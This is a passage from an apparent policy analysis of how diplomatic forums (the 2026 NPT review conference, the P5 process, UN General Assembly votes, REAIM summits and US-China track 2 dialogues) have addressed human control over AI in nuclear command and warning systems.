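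The conference president, Do Hung Viet of Vietnam, circulated his first draft, "Draft Zero", on 6 May, in the second week. In 2022, delegates saw nothing similar until the final week (Elbahtimy 2026, *The Clock Ticks Down*). Viet issued a 14-page revision, Rev. 1, on 13 May, followed by Rev. 2 and Rev. 3. The important change on AI came between the last two, which Elbahtimy compares in *One Day To Go*. The table shows both revisions beside the earlier texts.

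| Text | Human control | AI and other technologies | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Draft final document, 2022 | Not in the sentence on technology | The five would study and reduce vulnerabilities, avoid risky actions and hold regular dialogue | Russia blocked the document |
| Draft recommendations, May 2025 | "Meaningful human control" over nuclear weapons and delivery systems | Not reported | China objected to the phrase |
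| Revised recommendations, May 2025 | The five must reaffirm human control over decisions on use | More awareness of risks and opportunities | The committee did not adopt them |
| Rev. 2, May 2026 | "Full and effective maintenance at all times of human control" | Steps to reduce the risks of AI | Viet replaced it with Rev. 3 |
| Rev. 3, May 2026 | None | Discussions on the "risks and benefits" of emerging technologies | Viet did not put it forward for adoption |

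Rev. 2 was stronger than the 2025 revision or the American and Chinese leaders' statement of 2024 because it called for human control at all times, not only when a leader decides whether to use nuclear weapons. It might have given a non-nuclear state grounds to ask how officers check a warning. Rev. 3 gave no such grounds, since its only provision on the subject was one item in a list of risk-reduction measures, which the five nuclear-weapon states could have satisfied by holding a seminar. Viet also moved the sentence that a nuclear war "cannot be won and must never be fought" to the first operative paragraph, which Elbahtimy sees as rhetorical compensation for the cuts.

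It is not clear who wanted the AI language removed. InDepthNews reports that Russia alone had opposed it in earlier drafts. That would fit Russia's refusal to make its own pledge, but the claim rests on one outlet. A year earlier, China had objected to the word "meaningful", which the Rev. 2 phrase avoided. By the last day the text also no longer expressed concern about North Korea's nuclear programme or directly called on Russia and the United States to negotiate a successor to New START, according to Geo News' *UN nuclear nonproliferation talks fail after four weeks of negotiations* (2026).

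Despite these cuts, Viet announced on 22 May that he would not put the document forward for adoption. He said there had been difficulties with more than one section, but that "a very important reason" was paragraph 15, which stated that Iran could never "seek, develop or acquire any nuclear weapons". The Arms Control Association's *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes* (2026) cites diplomats who said the United States insisted on naming Iran. Iran refused, and objected that the text no longer condemned American and Israeli attacks on its nuclear facilities.

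Analysts disagree about how much that one paragraph explains. Goodman (2026), in *The 11th NPT Review Conference ends with a whimper*, writes that the conference deadlocked over a single regional issue, as in 2015 and 2022, and concludes that review conferences should not focus on such issues. Wan (2026), in *Looking Beyond the NPT Review Conference*, thinks the dispute over Iran hid the draft's own shortcomings. Wan's view is more persuasive on AI, because without that dispute the parties might have adopted Rev. 3, but the cycle would still have produced only an agreement to discuss emerging technologies.

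### What the five tell the others

The five nuclear-weapon states also meet on their own, in a forum known as the P5 process. It began in 2009, partly to show that the five took their disarmament obligations seriously. Senior officials or technical experts meet informally and irregularly to discuss nuclear doctrines, and heads of state have never taken part. The group's best-known product is a glossary of nuclear terms. Tensions among the five easily disrupt the meetings. The process stalled in 2018 after Russian agents poisoned Sergei Skripal, a former Russian spy, in England.

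The United States tried to bring AI into this process in March 2023. Alexandra Bell, a State Department official, said that the irresponsible use of AI to inform or support nuclear operations raised serious concerns. Williams doubted that much would come of this, because the group already had a full agenda and some of its members were not ready to discuss sensitive technologies.

The five nuclear-weapon states most recently met in New York in the week of 5 October 2026. The public knows about the meeting because diplomats spoke anonymously to *Arms Control Today*. None of the five governments had described what they discussed or decided, according to the Arms Control Association's *Nuclear-Weapon States Consult as Trump Talks Denuclearization* (2026). France, which chairs the process, had said in April that it would urge the five to discuss strategic risks, fissile material for weapons, the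 nuclear test ban and strategic stability. AI could come under strategic risks, but the French list did not name it. There is therefore no public evidence that the five discussed AI together in 2026, and non-nuclear states have no official account to consult.

Other claims about the P5 talks are also hard to check. Christopher Yeaw, the American official responsible for arms control, told the review conference in April that Washington had given the P5 detailed proposals on transparency, risk reduction and nuclear testing. The Arms Control Association's *Trump Claims to Discuss Arms Control in China* (2026) reports that diplomats could not confirm that a written proposal existed. In October, in the same week as the P5 meeting, Yeaw accused China and Russia of secret nuclear tests in a public presentation that several observers called confrontational. The next day Chinese officials denied having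 proposed the reciprocal visits to nuclear laboratories that CNN had reported.

Officials may speak more frankly in private, and a government is unlikely to describe weaknesses in its warning system to 190 others. But the five could publish an agenda, or say whether they had discussed human control, without revealing anything about their weapons. Britain set a precedent for greater openness in September 2019, when it went through its national report on nuclear weapons with other governments and outside experts at a conference it held. After the 2026 conference, Viet also asked the five to engage more widely on their policies and doctrines, though he saw growing interest in risk reduction among them, according to ExchangeMonitor's *NPT review conference president urges sustained dialogue among nuclear powers* (2026).

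### Where the cycle stops

Even a perfect final document would have left out four of the nine nuclear-armed states. The 2025 revision addressed "nuclear-weapon States", a term that excludes India, Israel, North Korea and Pakistan. The parties can criticise these four states but cannot ask them in the meeting how their officers check a warning.

The consensus rule does more damage than a veto over AI alone would, because the parties adopt the final document as a whole, and a paragraph that everyone accepts can be lost because a party rejects a different one. That happened to the paragraph on dialogue in 2022. None of the last three conferences failed because of AI. In 2015 the United States opposed plans for a zone free of nuclear weapons in the Middle East. The 2022 conference failed over the Zaporizhzhia nuclear plant, and the most recent one failed over Iran.

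The parties could decide on AI separately from other issues. In 1995 they adopted several decisions and a resolution, although they could not agree on a review of how the treaty was working. A separate decision on human control would not have to wait for agreement on Iran. But any party could still block it, and governments might want to keep the AI paragraph to trade for concessions on other issues.

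Only states are parties to the treaty and negotiate its text. Disarmament groups can address the delegates in one session, but companies, such as those that make image-recognition software for air forces, have no formal role. Williams notes that many of the relevant experts work in private industry and may be unfamiliar with the treaty. Diplomats could therefore ask for a technical safeguard without knowing whether anyone can build it, or whether a supplier knows that its product is used in a warning system.

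Older disputes also compete with AI for the conference's time. On the first morning in 2026, the United States and several other countries objected to Iran's election as one of the conference's vice-presidents. Delegates went on to argue about alleged nuclear tests, France's plan to enlarge its arsenal and the American nuclear weapons based in allied countries, according to Reaching Critical Will's *NPT News in Review* (2026), a disarmament group's critical account of the first week. Before the conference, Cesar Jaramillo had described the treaty in Pugwash's *The NPT at a Crossroads* (2026) as "a stage rather than a forum", where governments restate positions they have little prospect of reconciling.

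One of those disputes is over risk reduction. Jaramillo considers such measures valuable but fears they will become a substitute for disarmament, because they let nuclear-armed states appear responsible while keeping their weapons. Alvira finds the same suspicion among non-nuclear states. A pledge of human control can also raise this suspicion, so the African Group and the 2025 revision added that the commitment applied "pending the total elimination" of nuclear weapons. The five give up little by accepting this wording, and it makes the pledge easier for other states to accept.

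### Why governments might keep using it

Unlike a summit, the treaty gives non-nuclear states a legal claim on the five nuclear-weapon states. Article VI requires the parties to pursue negotiations in good faith on disarmament and on ending the nuclear arms race. Brazil's statement suggests that software that finds submarines could lead a rival to build more missiles. If that happens, non-nuclear states can argue that AI falls under an obligation the five have already accepted. The article sets no deadline and has no means of enforcement. The five have long interpreted it in their own favour, but they still have to defend their record to the other parties.

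All nine nuclear-armed states boycotted the first review conference of the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons in December 2026, according to WPXI's *UN conference urges nuclear nations to ensure human control of all weapons*. The treaty bans nuclear weapons outright. Its 75 parties warned about AI in command and early-warning systems and called on nuclear-armed states to ensure human control. They could agree on strong language partly because none of them would have to change a command system. The NPT's drafts were weaker, but five of the governments negotiating them would have had to comply.

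The P5 process gives those five states a place to meet that does not depend on one leader's interest. It has survived the standstill of 2018 and the war in Ukraine, and it includes Britain and France, which are not part of the dialogue announced in Shenzhen. Officials who want to raise AI would not have to negotiate a new format first, though regular meetings do not guarantee progress.

The cycle could also produce regular reports. A working paper for the 2026 conference, published by Japan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, called for the five nuclear-weapon states to report on their disarmament commitments in 2028, so that the 2030 conference could assess progress. Because the 2026 conference failed, that request has no agreed basis, but any of the five could still report voluntarily, without consensus. The others would learn more from a page on what people do at each step between a warning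 and a launch than from another endorsement of human control.

### Starting with nuclear inspections

Alvira doubts that the five will discuss AI in nuclear command in any detail at NPT meetings. She proposes starting with the use of AI in International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) safeguards, a topic she expects to be less divisive. Safeguards are the inspections and other checks the agency uses to verify that states do not divert civilian nuclear material to weapons.

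The agency's analysts search satellite images, scientific papers, news reports and other sources for signs of undeclared nuclear work, and can examine only some facilities closely. Software could help by identifying a new building in an image, translating a document, or sorting footage from the agency's surveillance cameras, which numbered more than 1,300 in 2021. Alvira wants human inspectors to keep making the judgements. She suggests that the agency brief the parties, that the conference president hold special sessions on AI, and that independent experts produce a study of the risks and benefits for all governments to use. She hopes this cooperation would prepare the parties to discuss more sensitive subjects later.

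Some of what the parties learned would apply to nuclear warning. Safeguards and nuclear warning both involve searching large amounts of data for a rare event, so most alarms can be false even when the software seldom errs. But the agency's analysts could take weeks to order another image or send an inspector, while officers who receive a missile warning have minutes. Success in safeguards would therefore be little evidence of whether people can supervise AI in a nuclear crisis.

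The proposal also concerns the wrong states. The treaty requires non-nuclear states to accept safeguards, while the five nuclear states it recognizes accept some voluntarily on civilian facilities and none on their command systems. Alvira acknowledges that many non-nuclear states resist stronger checks on themselves without progress on disarmament. They would have reason to object if talks about the dangers of AI in nuclear arsenals led to better surveillance of countries without nuclear weapons.

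Politics also affects safeguards. The 2026 conference, held a year after Alvira's article appeared, broke down over Iran's nuclear programme. If IAEA software flagged a suspicious building in Iran, Tehran would want to know who had trained it and on what data, and Washington might cite the result before an inspector had visited. Alvira lists confidentiality, bias and responsibility for errors among the questions the agency would have to answer, and these would be central to any such dispute.

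The drafts partly support Alvira's belief that governments find the benefits of AI easier to discuss. In 2025, after El Salvador and others asked for more attention to the benefits, the chair's revision mentioned opportunities and kept the reference to human control. In 2026, Rev. 3 kept "risks and benefits" but dropped human control. Discussing benefits can thus draw in reluctant governments, but it can also give them something harmless to agree on instead of a commitment. Alvira's plan would be worth trying for the IAEA's sake. Non-nuclear states would have more reason to support it if the five nuclear-weapon states agreed at the same time to report on the human role in their own nuclear decisions.

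## Have wider intergovernmental forums done better?

The UN General Assembly has adopted a text on AI in nuclear command, which the parties to the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) could not do. In December 2025 it demanded that humans keep control of these systems, but none of the nine nuclear-armed states voted in favour. Four of them had endorsed a similar sentence in a non-binding document at a smaller summit in Seoul the year before.

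The table lists the main forums and the nuclear-armed states in each. For the two voluntary texts, it lists the states that endorsed each one, whether or not they attended a meeting.

| Forum | Nuclear-armed states inside | Outside | How it decides | Result on AI in nuclear command |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NPT review cycle | China, France, Russia, the UK and the US | India, Israel and Pakistan; North Korea's status is disputed | Consensus | Drafts only |
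| Conference on Disarmament | All nine | None | Consensus among 65 members | None |
| UN General Assembly | All nine | None | Majority vote on non-binding resolutions | A resolution in December 2025 |
| Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM), Seoul text of 2024 | France, Pakistan, the UK and the US | China, India, Israel, North Korea and Russia | Each state chooses whether to endorse | A sentence on human control |
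| US-led Political Declaration of 2023 | France, Israel, the UK and the US | China, India, North Korea, Pakistan and Russia | Each state chooses whether to endorse | None; the sentence was in an early version only |
| Creating an Environment for Nuclear Disarmament (CEND) | All except North Korea | North Korea | Discussion without votes | No public commitment |

### Forums that already include the missing states

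The four states outside the NPT do have places to meet the other five. One is the Conference on Disarmament in Geneva, where governments negotiated the bans on chemical weapons and nuclear tests. Its members need consensus even to agree on a programme of work, and they have not negotiated a treaty since the test ban of 1996.

The test ban is also a precedent for going around a veto. India blocked the text in the Conference in August 1996, so Australia took it to the General Assembly, which adopted it the next month by 158 votes to 3. By October 2025, 187 states had signed the treaty and 178 had ratified it, according to an Australian statement in UN Transcripts' *First Committee, 21st plenary meeting* (2025). It is still not in force because 44 named states must ratify it first, and three of them, India, Pakistan and North Korea, have not even signed. Yet only North Korea has announced a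 nuclear explosion since India and Pakistan tested weapons in 1998, and the majority vote may have helped to make testing unusual.

At the same meeting, India and Pakistan both said they wanted the Conference to negotiate a comprehensive convention on nuclear weapons. Their preference for the Conference is understandable, since either could block a text it disliked there. Mexico regretted that the Conference was still unable to begin new negotiations.

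CEND, an American initiative, was more informal. About 40 states met in Washington in July 2019 to discuss what would have to change in international security before states could disarm. One working group dealt with interim measures to reduce nuclear risk. Nobody had to vote or sign anything, which may be why India, Israel and Pakistan took part. Disarmament advocates suspected that the United States wanted to attach conditions to a disarmament obligation it had already accepted. CEND is evidence that eight of the nine nuclear-armed states will meet if the agenda is loose enough, but it has produced no published agreement that changed how any of them runs its nuclear forces.

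### What the General Assembly demanded

Mexico began consulting other governments on a draft resolution in July 2025 and introduced it in October in the First Committee, the UN General Assembly's disarmament committee. The Assembly adopted it as resolution 80/23, *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence* (2025). The Assembly demands that, until states eliminate nuclear weapons, humans keep "control and oversight" of nuclear command, control and communications systems, including those that use AI. It urges nuclear-weapon states to publish policies that put this into practice and to rule out systems that would "autonomously initiate decisions" on nuclear use. It also asks them to report voluntarily to relevant forums on what they have done, without harming their national security.

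This demand is broader than the sentence that the American and Chinese leaders agreed on in Lima in 2024, which covers only the decision to use nuclear weapons. The resolution applies to the systems themselves, including the software that processes a warning. State B, the imaginary country where a program calculates the probability of an attack and no officer reviews the figure, could easily keep the Lima promise but would find it harder to claim that humans oversee its warning system. The Assembly did not define control or oversight, so State B could still argue that its leader, who sees the program's recommendation, is the overseer.

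The request for published policies may apply to fewer countries than the demand does, because the Assembly addressed the request to "nuclear-weapon States", a term that covers only five countries in the NPT. India also calls itself a nuclear-weapon State, but Israel could say that the request does not apply to it.

The preamble describes the dangers in more detail than any of the leaders' statements. AI could distort the information people use to make decisions and shorten the time they have to respond. It could malfunction, or an intruder could exploit it. It could also produce "hallucinations", the false but plausible statements language models are known for. The Assembly adds that AI might help verify disarmament.

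Assembly resolutions on such matters are recommendations, so even the word "demands" creates no legal duty. Mexico's representative stressed that the draft had no budget and set up no new process. This made it easier to support, but it also left nobody responsible for checking whether governments did what the Assembly asked.

### How the nine states voted

The committee approved the draft on 31 October 2025 by 115 votes to 8, with 44 abstentions, according to Reaching Critical Will's *First Committee Monitor, Vol. 23, No. 6*. The full Assembly adopted it on 1 December by 118 votes to 9, again with 44 abstentions. Six of the nine states that voted against it have nuclear weapons. The other three were Argentina, Burundi and the Central African Republic, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee* (2025).

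On the same day, the Assembly adopted a broader resolution on military AI by 167 votes to 5, with 5 abstentions. The table compares the nine states' positions on the two texts.

| State | AI in nuclear command | Military AI in general |
|---|---|---|
| United States | Against | Against |
| Russia | Against | Against |
| Israel | Against | Against |
| North Korea | Against | Against |
| United Kingdom | Against | Co-sponsor |
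| France | Against | Co-sponsor |
| Pakistan | Abstained | Co-sponsor |
| China | Abstained | Neither opposed nor abstained |
| India | Abstained | Neither opposed nor abstained |

*Global Governance of the AI Nuclear Nexus*, a commentary from RSIS, a Singapore research school, reports that all nuclear weapons states either opposed the nuclear text or abstained. The three abstentions in the table are inferred from this.

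Russia gave the fullest explanation. Its delegate told the committee that it was counterproductive to separate the nuclear uses of AI from strategic stability as a whole, and that states with nuclear weapons should be the main participants in such sensitive talks. He also called the draft premature, because governments did not agree on what "artificial intelligence" or "human control" meant, so any commitment could be interpreted in different ways.

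Russia's point about definitions is fair, and China had made a similar one about "meaningful human control" in the NPT meetings. But Mexico's draft called for governments to develop common understandings, the work Russia said was missing. Russia also voted against the broader resolution, in which the Assembly only arranged for states to exchange views, so its objection seems to go beyond the wording or the nuclear subject.

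The Trump administration objected to international rules on AI in general. The Arms Control Association's *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI* quotes the American delegation's warning that the broader resolution could lead to "a global governance regime" with central control over a critical technology. The association thinks the American vote on the nuclear resolution reflected the same outlook. Later events support this reading, since in November 2026 the administration was willing to talk with China about human involvement in military decisions, so it probably objected to the forum more than the principle.

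Britain and France's votes against the resolution are puzzling, because in it the Assembly takes note of their long-standing policy of human control. One plausible reason is that their policy covers only the actions each government judges critical, while the Assembly's demand covers whole systems. The forum may also have mattered. In France's *Explanation of vote* (2025) on that year's nuclear resolutions, France, Britain and the United States together called the NPT the foundation for a world without nuclear weapons.

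China, India, Israel, North Korea and Pakistan spoke at the meeting before the committee vote to explain their votes on other drafts, but none mentioned the one on AI. China's abstention is consistent with its earlier positions. Mexico's text left out the word "meaningful" and quoted the Lima statement, but it applied human control to far more than the decision to launch. Pakistan's abstention is harder to explain, since a year earlier in Seoul it had joined Britain and France in endorsing almost the same wording.

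### What other states thought of the text

Several governments without nuclear weapons had reservations too. Japan, Switzerland and Egypt explained theirs after the vote, in UN Transcripts' *First Committee, 23rd plenary meeting* (2025). Japan, an American ally, abstained because it wanted a better balance between the risks and the opportunities of AI. Australia, also an ally, made a similar criticism at the committee's 21st meeting, the day before the vote, but voted in favour because it thought the text sent nuclear-armed states an important signal that others expected human control.

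Switzerland voted for the resolution but made the most precise criticisms. Its delegate said the text did not address what is specific to human control of nuclear weapons and was too vague about how the follow-up work should proceed. He also thought the paragraph on malfunction and intrusion confused the risks of all digital systems with those particular to AI. A ban on machine learning, for example, would not stop an enemy from breaking into a warning computer that contains no AI.

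Egypt, by contrast, supported the resolution but regretted that Mexico had given up much of its original ambition in order to attract wider agreement. Its delegate said the nuclear-armed states had "still elected to turn their back". He also disliked the word "possible" in the title because he considered the risks real.

The subject came up again in the First Committee in October 2026, when India said that humans should decide whether to use nuclear weapons. It is unclear whether the Assembly voted on a second resolution that autumn.

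### The broader resolution and the Geneva meeting

The resolution on military AI in general, sponsored by the Netherlands and South Korea, won 49 more votes than the nuclear one. Britain and France, which had opposed the nuclear resolution, did not oppose it. The nuclear subject was probably not the only reason for the difference, because the Assembly made no demand in the broader text about how any government runs its forces. It decided that states would meet in Geneva for three days in 2026 to exchange views.

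The exchange was based on a June 2025 report by the UN secretary-general, António Guterres. He compiled it from 49 submissions, 31 of them from member states, according to *Artificial intelligence and international peace and security* (Bruun, Palayer and Boulanin, 2026). A year earlier, 73 states had responded to a similar request on autonomous weapons. Bruun and her co-authors infer that governments have more capacity to address autonomous weapons, or at least more developed positions on them. If so, many of the 167 governments that voted to discuss military AI did not yet have much to contribute.

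In his conclusions, Guterres urged all nuclear-armed states to agree that humans, not machines, would make any decision on the use of nuclear weapons. Britain, France and Pakistan co-sponsored a discussion of the report containing this request, though they would not vote for Mexico's more demanding text. Because the discussion had a general heading, they could take part without accepting a special rule for nuclear forces.

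The Geneva meeting of 15–17 June 2026 was the first gathering under UN auspices on military AI and international security, according to Klare's *UN Members Discuss AI in the Military Domain* (2026). The Assembly let companies, researchers, civil society groups and the Red Cross take part alongside governments, which the NPT's negotiating sessions do not allow. But participants had a mandate only to share views, including on "next steps", not to negotiate an agreement.

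Bruun and her co-authors see the choice of Geneva as a way to use the expertise diplomats there had gained in the talks on autonomous weapons. They regard the meeting as a step towards the dedicated, inclusive process that Guterres wanted. Some governments had told him that initiatives outside the UN, while useful, could fragment the debate and undermine talks that include everyone.

### One sentence in three summit texts

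The most important of those outside initiatives are the US-led declaration of 2023 and the REAIM summits, which the Netherlands and South Korea began that year. Both have addressed the sentence from Britain, France and the United States on human control of nuclear decisions.

The United States included the sentence in the first version of its declaration, published at the opening REAIM summit in The Hague in February 2023, but removed it before governments began to endorse the text that November. Removing it won wider support for the American rules on conventional military AI but left the declaration without its only provision on nuclear command. Even with that change, only four nuclear-armed states endorsed the declaration, all of them Western countries or close American partners.

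The "Blueprint for Action" of the second REAIM summit, held in Seoul in September 2024, repeated the sentence almost unchanged, but added that it did not affect the ultimate goal of a world free of nuclear weapons. About 60 states endorsed the blueprint, including Britain, France, Pakistan, the United States and many states without nuclear weapons. China attended but did not endorse it, although it had supported a more general call to action at the first summit, in The Hague. The organisers had not invited Russia to the Hague summit.

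The third summit, planned for September 2025, took place in A Coruña, Spain, in February 2026. Reuters reported that only 35 of the 85 countries present endorsed its declaration. Britain and France endorsed it, but China and the United States did not. Whatever the declaration required on nuclear weapons, it could not extend the Seoul sentence to China, and it no longer had American support. The United States had changed its position in less than 18 months, during which it had also changed presidents.

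When a state refuses to sign a voluntary text, the others can still go ahead. This helped in Seoul, where nobody had to satisfy China or Russia, but it also let governments in A Coruña leave without negotiating over their objections.

### Does a pledge of human control make nuclear use legitimate?

The non-nuclear states that objected to the sentence in 2023 did not want machines to launch nuclear weapons, but they worried that by declaring that a human must decide on nuclear use, governments might seem to accept that a human is entitled to decide in favour of it. The allies' wording encourages this reading because it refers to "sovereign decisions concerning nuclear weapons employment". A government that considers all nuclear use unlawful would be endorsing a phrase that treats such use as a state's sovereign choice.

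The problem is more serious for parties to the nuclear ban treaty, which forbids them to help or encourage anyone to use nuclear weapons. A rule about how to make the decision to use these weapons properly can look like advice on how to do what the treaty forbids. Nuclear-armed states could also cite other countries' endorsement of such a rule as evidence that the rest of the world considers them responsible.

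The objection fails logically, because a ban on one way of doing something does not permit the other ways. A law against operating while drunk does not allow sober surgeons to operate without the patient's consent. A government can consistently hold both that no machine may launch a nuclear weapon and that nobody may launch one.

But diplomats have to consider how others will use a sentence as well as what it implies, so the better reply is to change the wording. The Seoul text did this with its clause on a world free of nuclear weapons. In Mexico's resolution, the Assembly says that elimination is the only absolute guarantee against nuclear use, that the demand applies until elimination is achieved, and that risk reduction is no substitute for disarmament. The quotation from British and French policy stops after "sovereign decisions", which leaves out the words most likely to offend, those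 about using nuclear weapons, though the drafters may only have wanted to save space.

The votes suggest that this wording satisfied most of the states concerned. Mexico, a party to the ban treaty, wrote the resolution, and Egypt supported it despite complaining that the text was too weak. The objection remains, since any wording that reassures opponents of nuclear weapons can annoy the states that have them. But Britain and France had accepted a reference to eventual disarmament in Seoul, so that reference alone is unlikely to explain their votes against Mexico's text.

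### The ban treaty conference

The first review conference of the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons, which ended in New York on 4 December 2026, provides the strongest evidence that opponents of nuclear weapons can endorse human control. *Experts Warn Against AI Risks, Rising Defense Budgets on Nuclear Weapons* (Karim, 2026) reports that participants at a forum before the conference heard that AI could give leaders less time to weigh their options and calm a crisis. Braulio Fausto, a disarmament adviser at Mexico's UN mission, was one of the speakers on AI.

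In their declaration, the treaty's parties called on nuclear-armed states to ensure human control and also described an immediate end to reliance on nuclear weapons in military doctrines as "imperative". Making both demands together addresses the worry about legitimacy, because nobody could mistake the first for approval of nuclear use.

The nuclear-armed states boycotted the conference, but 26 states that had signed the treaty without ratifying it and 46 observers joined the 75 parties, for a total of 147 governments, WPXI reported. Observers do not have to accept the declaration, and their presence may show curiosity more than support.

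Melissa Parke, who leads the International Campaign to Abolish Nuclear Weapons, argued that the conference had affected the nuclear powers even though they did not attend. She pointed out that Britain had just opened an inquiry into its nuclear test veterans and that France had widened its law on compensation for victims. The timing suggests a link, but domestic campaigns could also explain both decisions. Neither decision concerns how officers use computers, and a government can compensate people for past tests far more easily than it can let outsiders examine its warning system.

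### What wide membership bought and cost

A recorded vote exposes positions that consensus can hide. When the sentence on human control disappeared from the NPT draft in May 2026, outsiders could not tell who had wanted it removed. In the General Assembly, they could see how every state voted, and no single state could stop the others. The vote also put Israel and North Korea, which have no published policy on AI in nuclear decisions, on record for the first time.

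But a vote is a crude guide to a government's policy. The British and French promise of human control covers more steps than the Chinese one, yet anyone who looked only at the result would conclude that Britain and France rejected human control while China had doubts about it. A rival state's military planner who took the vote literally would prepare for the wrong dangers.

Compromise also gained Mexico less than it might have hoped, because softer wording reduced opposition but added very little support. On the same day in December 2025, the Assembly passed its annual resolution in support of the ban treaty by 119 votes to 45, with 12 abstentions. Mexico's text, which did not ask any state to give up weapons, passed by 118 votes to 9, with 44 abstentions. The totals do not show how each state moved, but Japan opposed the ban treaty resolution and abstained on Mexico's.

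*The UNGA Blueprint on AI in NC3* (2026), from the Indian think tank ORF, calls the resolution a cautious step limited by rivalry and by the divide between nuclear and non-nuclear states. RSIS is more hopeful and describes it as an important platform for further talks. India stated its principle in the same committee a year after it had abstained, which lends the hopeful view some support, though there is no evidence that the resolution caused the statement. Still, a yearly debate gives a government a regular chance to change its position without seeming to yield to a rival.

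The same debate leaves little time for detail. In 2025 the committee dealt with 63 draft texts. Each delegation had five minutes to explain all its votes on a group of drafts before the microphone cut out automatically. Russia covered the AI draft and two others in a single five-minute speech. That is too little time to work out which checks an officer should make before passing on a warning, and few governments would want to discuss those checks in front of 192 others.

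The Geneva talks on autonomous weapons better show what patient work in a large forum can achieve. They take place under a convention that includes every nuclear-armed state except North Korea, and a group of government experts has led them since 2017. In 2025 the experts met for ten days and went through a draft text line by line. According to Bruun and colleagues, most states came to support the phrase "context-appropriate human control and judgment", which combines "control", the word many governments prefer, with "judgment", the word the United States prefers. India and Israel still questioned whether the phrase would require control during design and deployment as well as use. The experts also haven't settled whether existing law already requires such control, or whether they should negotiate a treaty. It has taken more than ten years of discussion to get this far, even though governments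 are much more willing to describe these weapons than their nuclear command systems.

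## What do unofficial expert dialogues achieve?

People who do not speak for a government can discuss nuclear command systems for longer and in more detail than diplomats usually do. Since 2019, unofficial dialogues have produced definitions, warnings and draft pledges on AI and nuclear weapons, and some of the pledges resemble what governments later announced. There is no public proof that any of them changed how a nuclear-armed state uses AI. Scientists' meetings affected nuclear policy in a few cases during the Cold War, but this usually took years and required a leader who was ready to listen.

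### From a private meeting to a government

In unofficial (track 2) talks, a professor or a retired general can raise points that an official cannot safely raise, because they count as private opinions. An official who asks how a rival's officers check a missile warning may sound like a spy. If he suggests a compromise and the other side refuses it, he has weakened his government's position and gained nothing. Organisers usually keep track 2 talks closed and forbid participants to reveal who said what. Governments therefore have "total deniability", as R. David Edelman, a former White House official, puts it in Brookings' *From Geneva* (2026). Publicity can ruin such a meeting, but a public event needs it to have any effect. The European Leadership Network's *Beyond the Rome Declaration* (2026) describes one such event, an assembly of Nobel laureates in Rome.

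Suppose an American participant suggests that the two governments exchange test results for their warning software. A Chinese participant replies that his country's armed forces would never share them, but might describe how they train officers to question the software. The two then write a proposal that each could defend at home.

Participants still have to get their ideas to officials, a step specialists call transfer. Some give briefings, as SIPRI researchers did when they briefed officials and experts in Stockholm on the findings of earlier dialogues about nuclear escalation. Others supply a text that officials can adapt, as American and Chinese scientists did with the glossary that preceded the official P5 glossary. A participant may also take a government job and bring the idea along. Edelman says officials need such help because they have no time for 100-hour dialogues or 50-page studies.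 In his view, a track 2 group can never claim better access than diplomats have, so it has to offer better ideas.

Track 1.5 talks can get proposals to governments faster because officials take part. In August 2026 about 40 people, including Chinese officials and American business figures, discussed AI among other subjects at a China–US track 1.5 meeting in Beijing. The Asia Society, an American non-profit, and the Chinese Communist Party's International Department hosted the meeting, according to *Third China-US Track 1.5 Dialogue held in Beijing* (2026), a report in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times. An official can take a useful proposal to his ministry the next day, but other participants may speak less freely in front of him.

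### Seven years of American and Chinese talks

The best-documented dialogue on AI is the one that produced the parallel glossaries. Brookings and Tsinghua University have run it since October 2019. They had held 14 rounds by June 2026, according to *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S.* (Xiao, Sun and colleagues, 2026). Fu Ying, a former Chinese vice foreign minister, and John Allen, a retired American general, led the early meetings. The American side now includes Colin Kahl, who ran the Pentagon's policy office until 2023. Edelman says mutual interest has sustained the talks despite a lack of mutual trust. Ryan Hass, another American participant, remembers meetings that seemed to achieve nothing, followed by sudden advances.

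The participants first compared definitions and have since moved on to proposals. Sisson, in *Steps toward AI governance in the military domain*, suggested criteria the two governments could use to decide which possible causes of a crisis to deal with first, such as the number of foreseeable scenarios or how soon a technology will be ready. She noted that there is no accepted method for estimating how likely such crises are. In reply, Kahl proposed that the governments add to the 2024 Biden–Xi statement a pledge not to use AI to interfere with each other's nuclear command, control and communications (NC3). He also suggested that they exchange documents on how they test military AI, without sharing the code.

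Kahl's pledge covers more than launches, but it would be very hard to verify. Kahl notes that software for cyberattacks can sit on military or civilian networks, and that outsiders can hardly tell whether a military system contains AI. A government that discovered an intruder in its warning network would struggle to prove that the intruder had used AI.

In Brookings' *Advancing human control of military AI*, published in September 2026, Sisson and Jiang Tianjiao of Fudan University in Shanghai made narrower proposals. Sisson would allow only humans to start an AI-enabled cyberattack on the other country's NC3 or strategically important infrastructure, though a government could still order one. Jiang would forbid AI to attack nuclear command systems autonomously or to decide independently on nuclear use. He also asked for a military hotline for AI incidents and a shared definition of "meaningful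 human control". After seven years of dialogue and two sets of definitions, he was evidently still worried that the two countries could use the same words to justify different degrees of autonomy.

Neither government has publicly endorsed these proposals, according to The Straits Times' *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks*. Later that month, the White House announced a channel for AI incidents that looks a lot like Jiang's hotline, but the resemblance is weak evidence that the experts influenced policy. According to War on the Rocks' *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?* (2026), American officials had themselves proposed a way for the two countries to notify each other of AI-related security incidents when Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent met Vice Premier He Lifeng before the summit. The officials may have taken the idea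 from the experts, but hotlines are an obvious remedy with a long history, and the experts may equally have known what officials were planning.

Jiang's version also has a practical weakness. Jiang wants the hotline because automated cyberattacks could escalate too fast for people to intervene. But Carla Freeman of Johns Hopkins University argues that nobody in the Chinese system wants to talk to the Americans in a crisis until the top leaders have agreed on a response, which may take days. If Freeman is right, the officer who answers a new line would need new instructions.

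### Who can claim credit?

Brookings' *How will artificial intelligence impact security relations* lists agreements to emphasise human control over nuclear decisions among the dialogue's contributions. The American and Chinese presidents endorsed the same principle in Lima in November 2024. But the American position could plausibly have come from Chris McGuire's suggestion inside the White House in 2021 and the joint promise with Britain and France a year later. If the dialogue had any influence, it was probably greater on the Chinese side, where former officials and retired officers could explain the idea to people they knew, though no published memo or recollection shows that they did.

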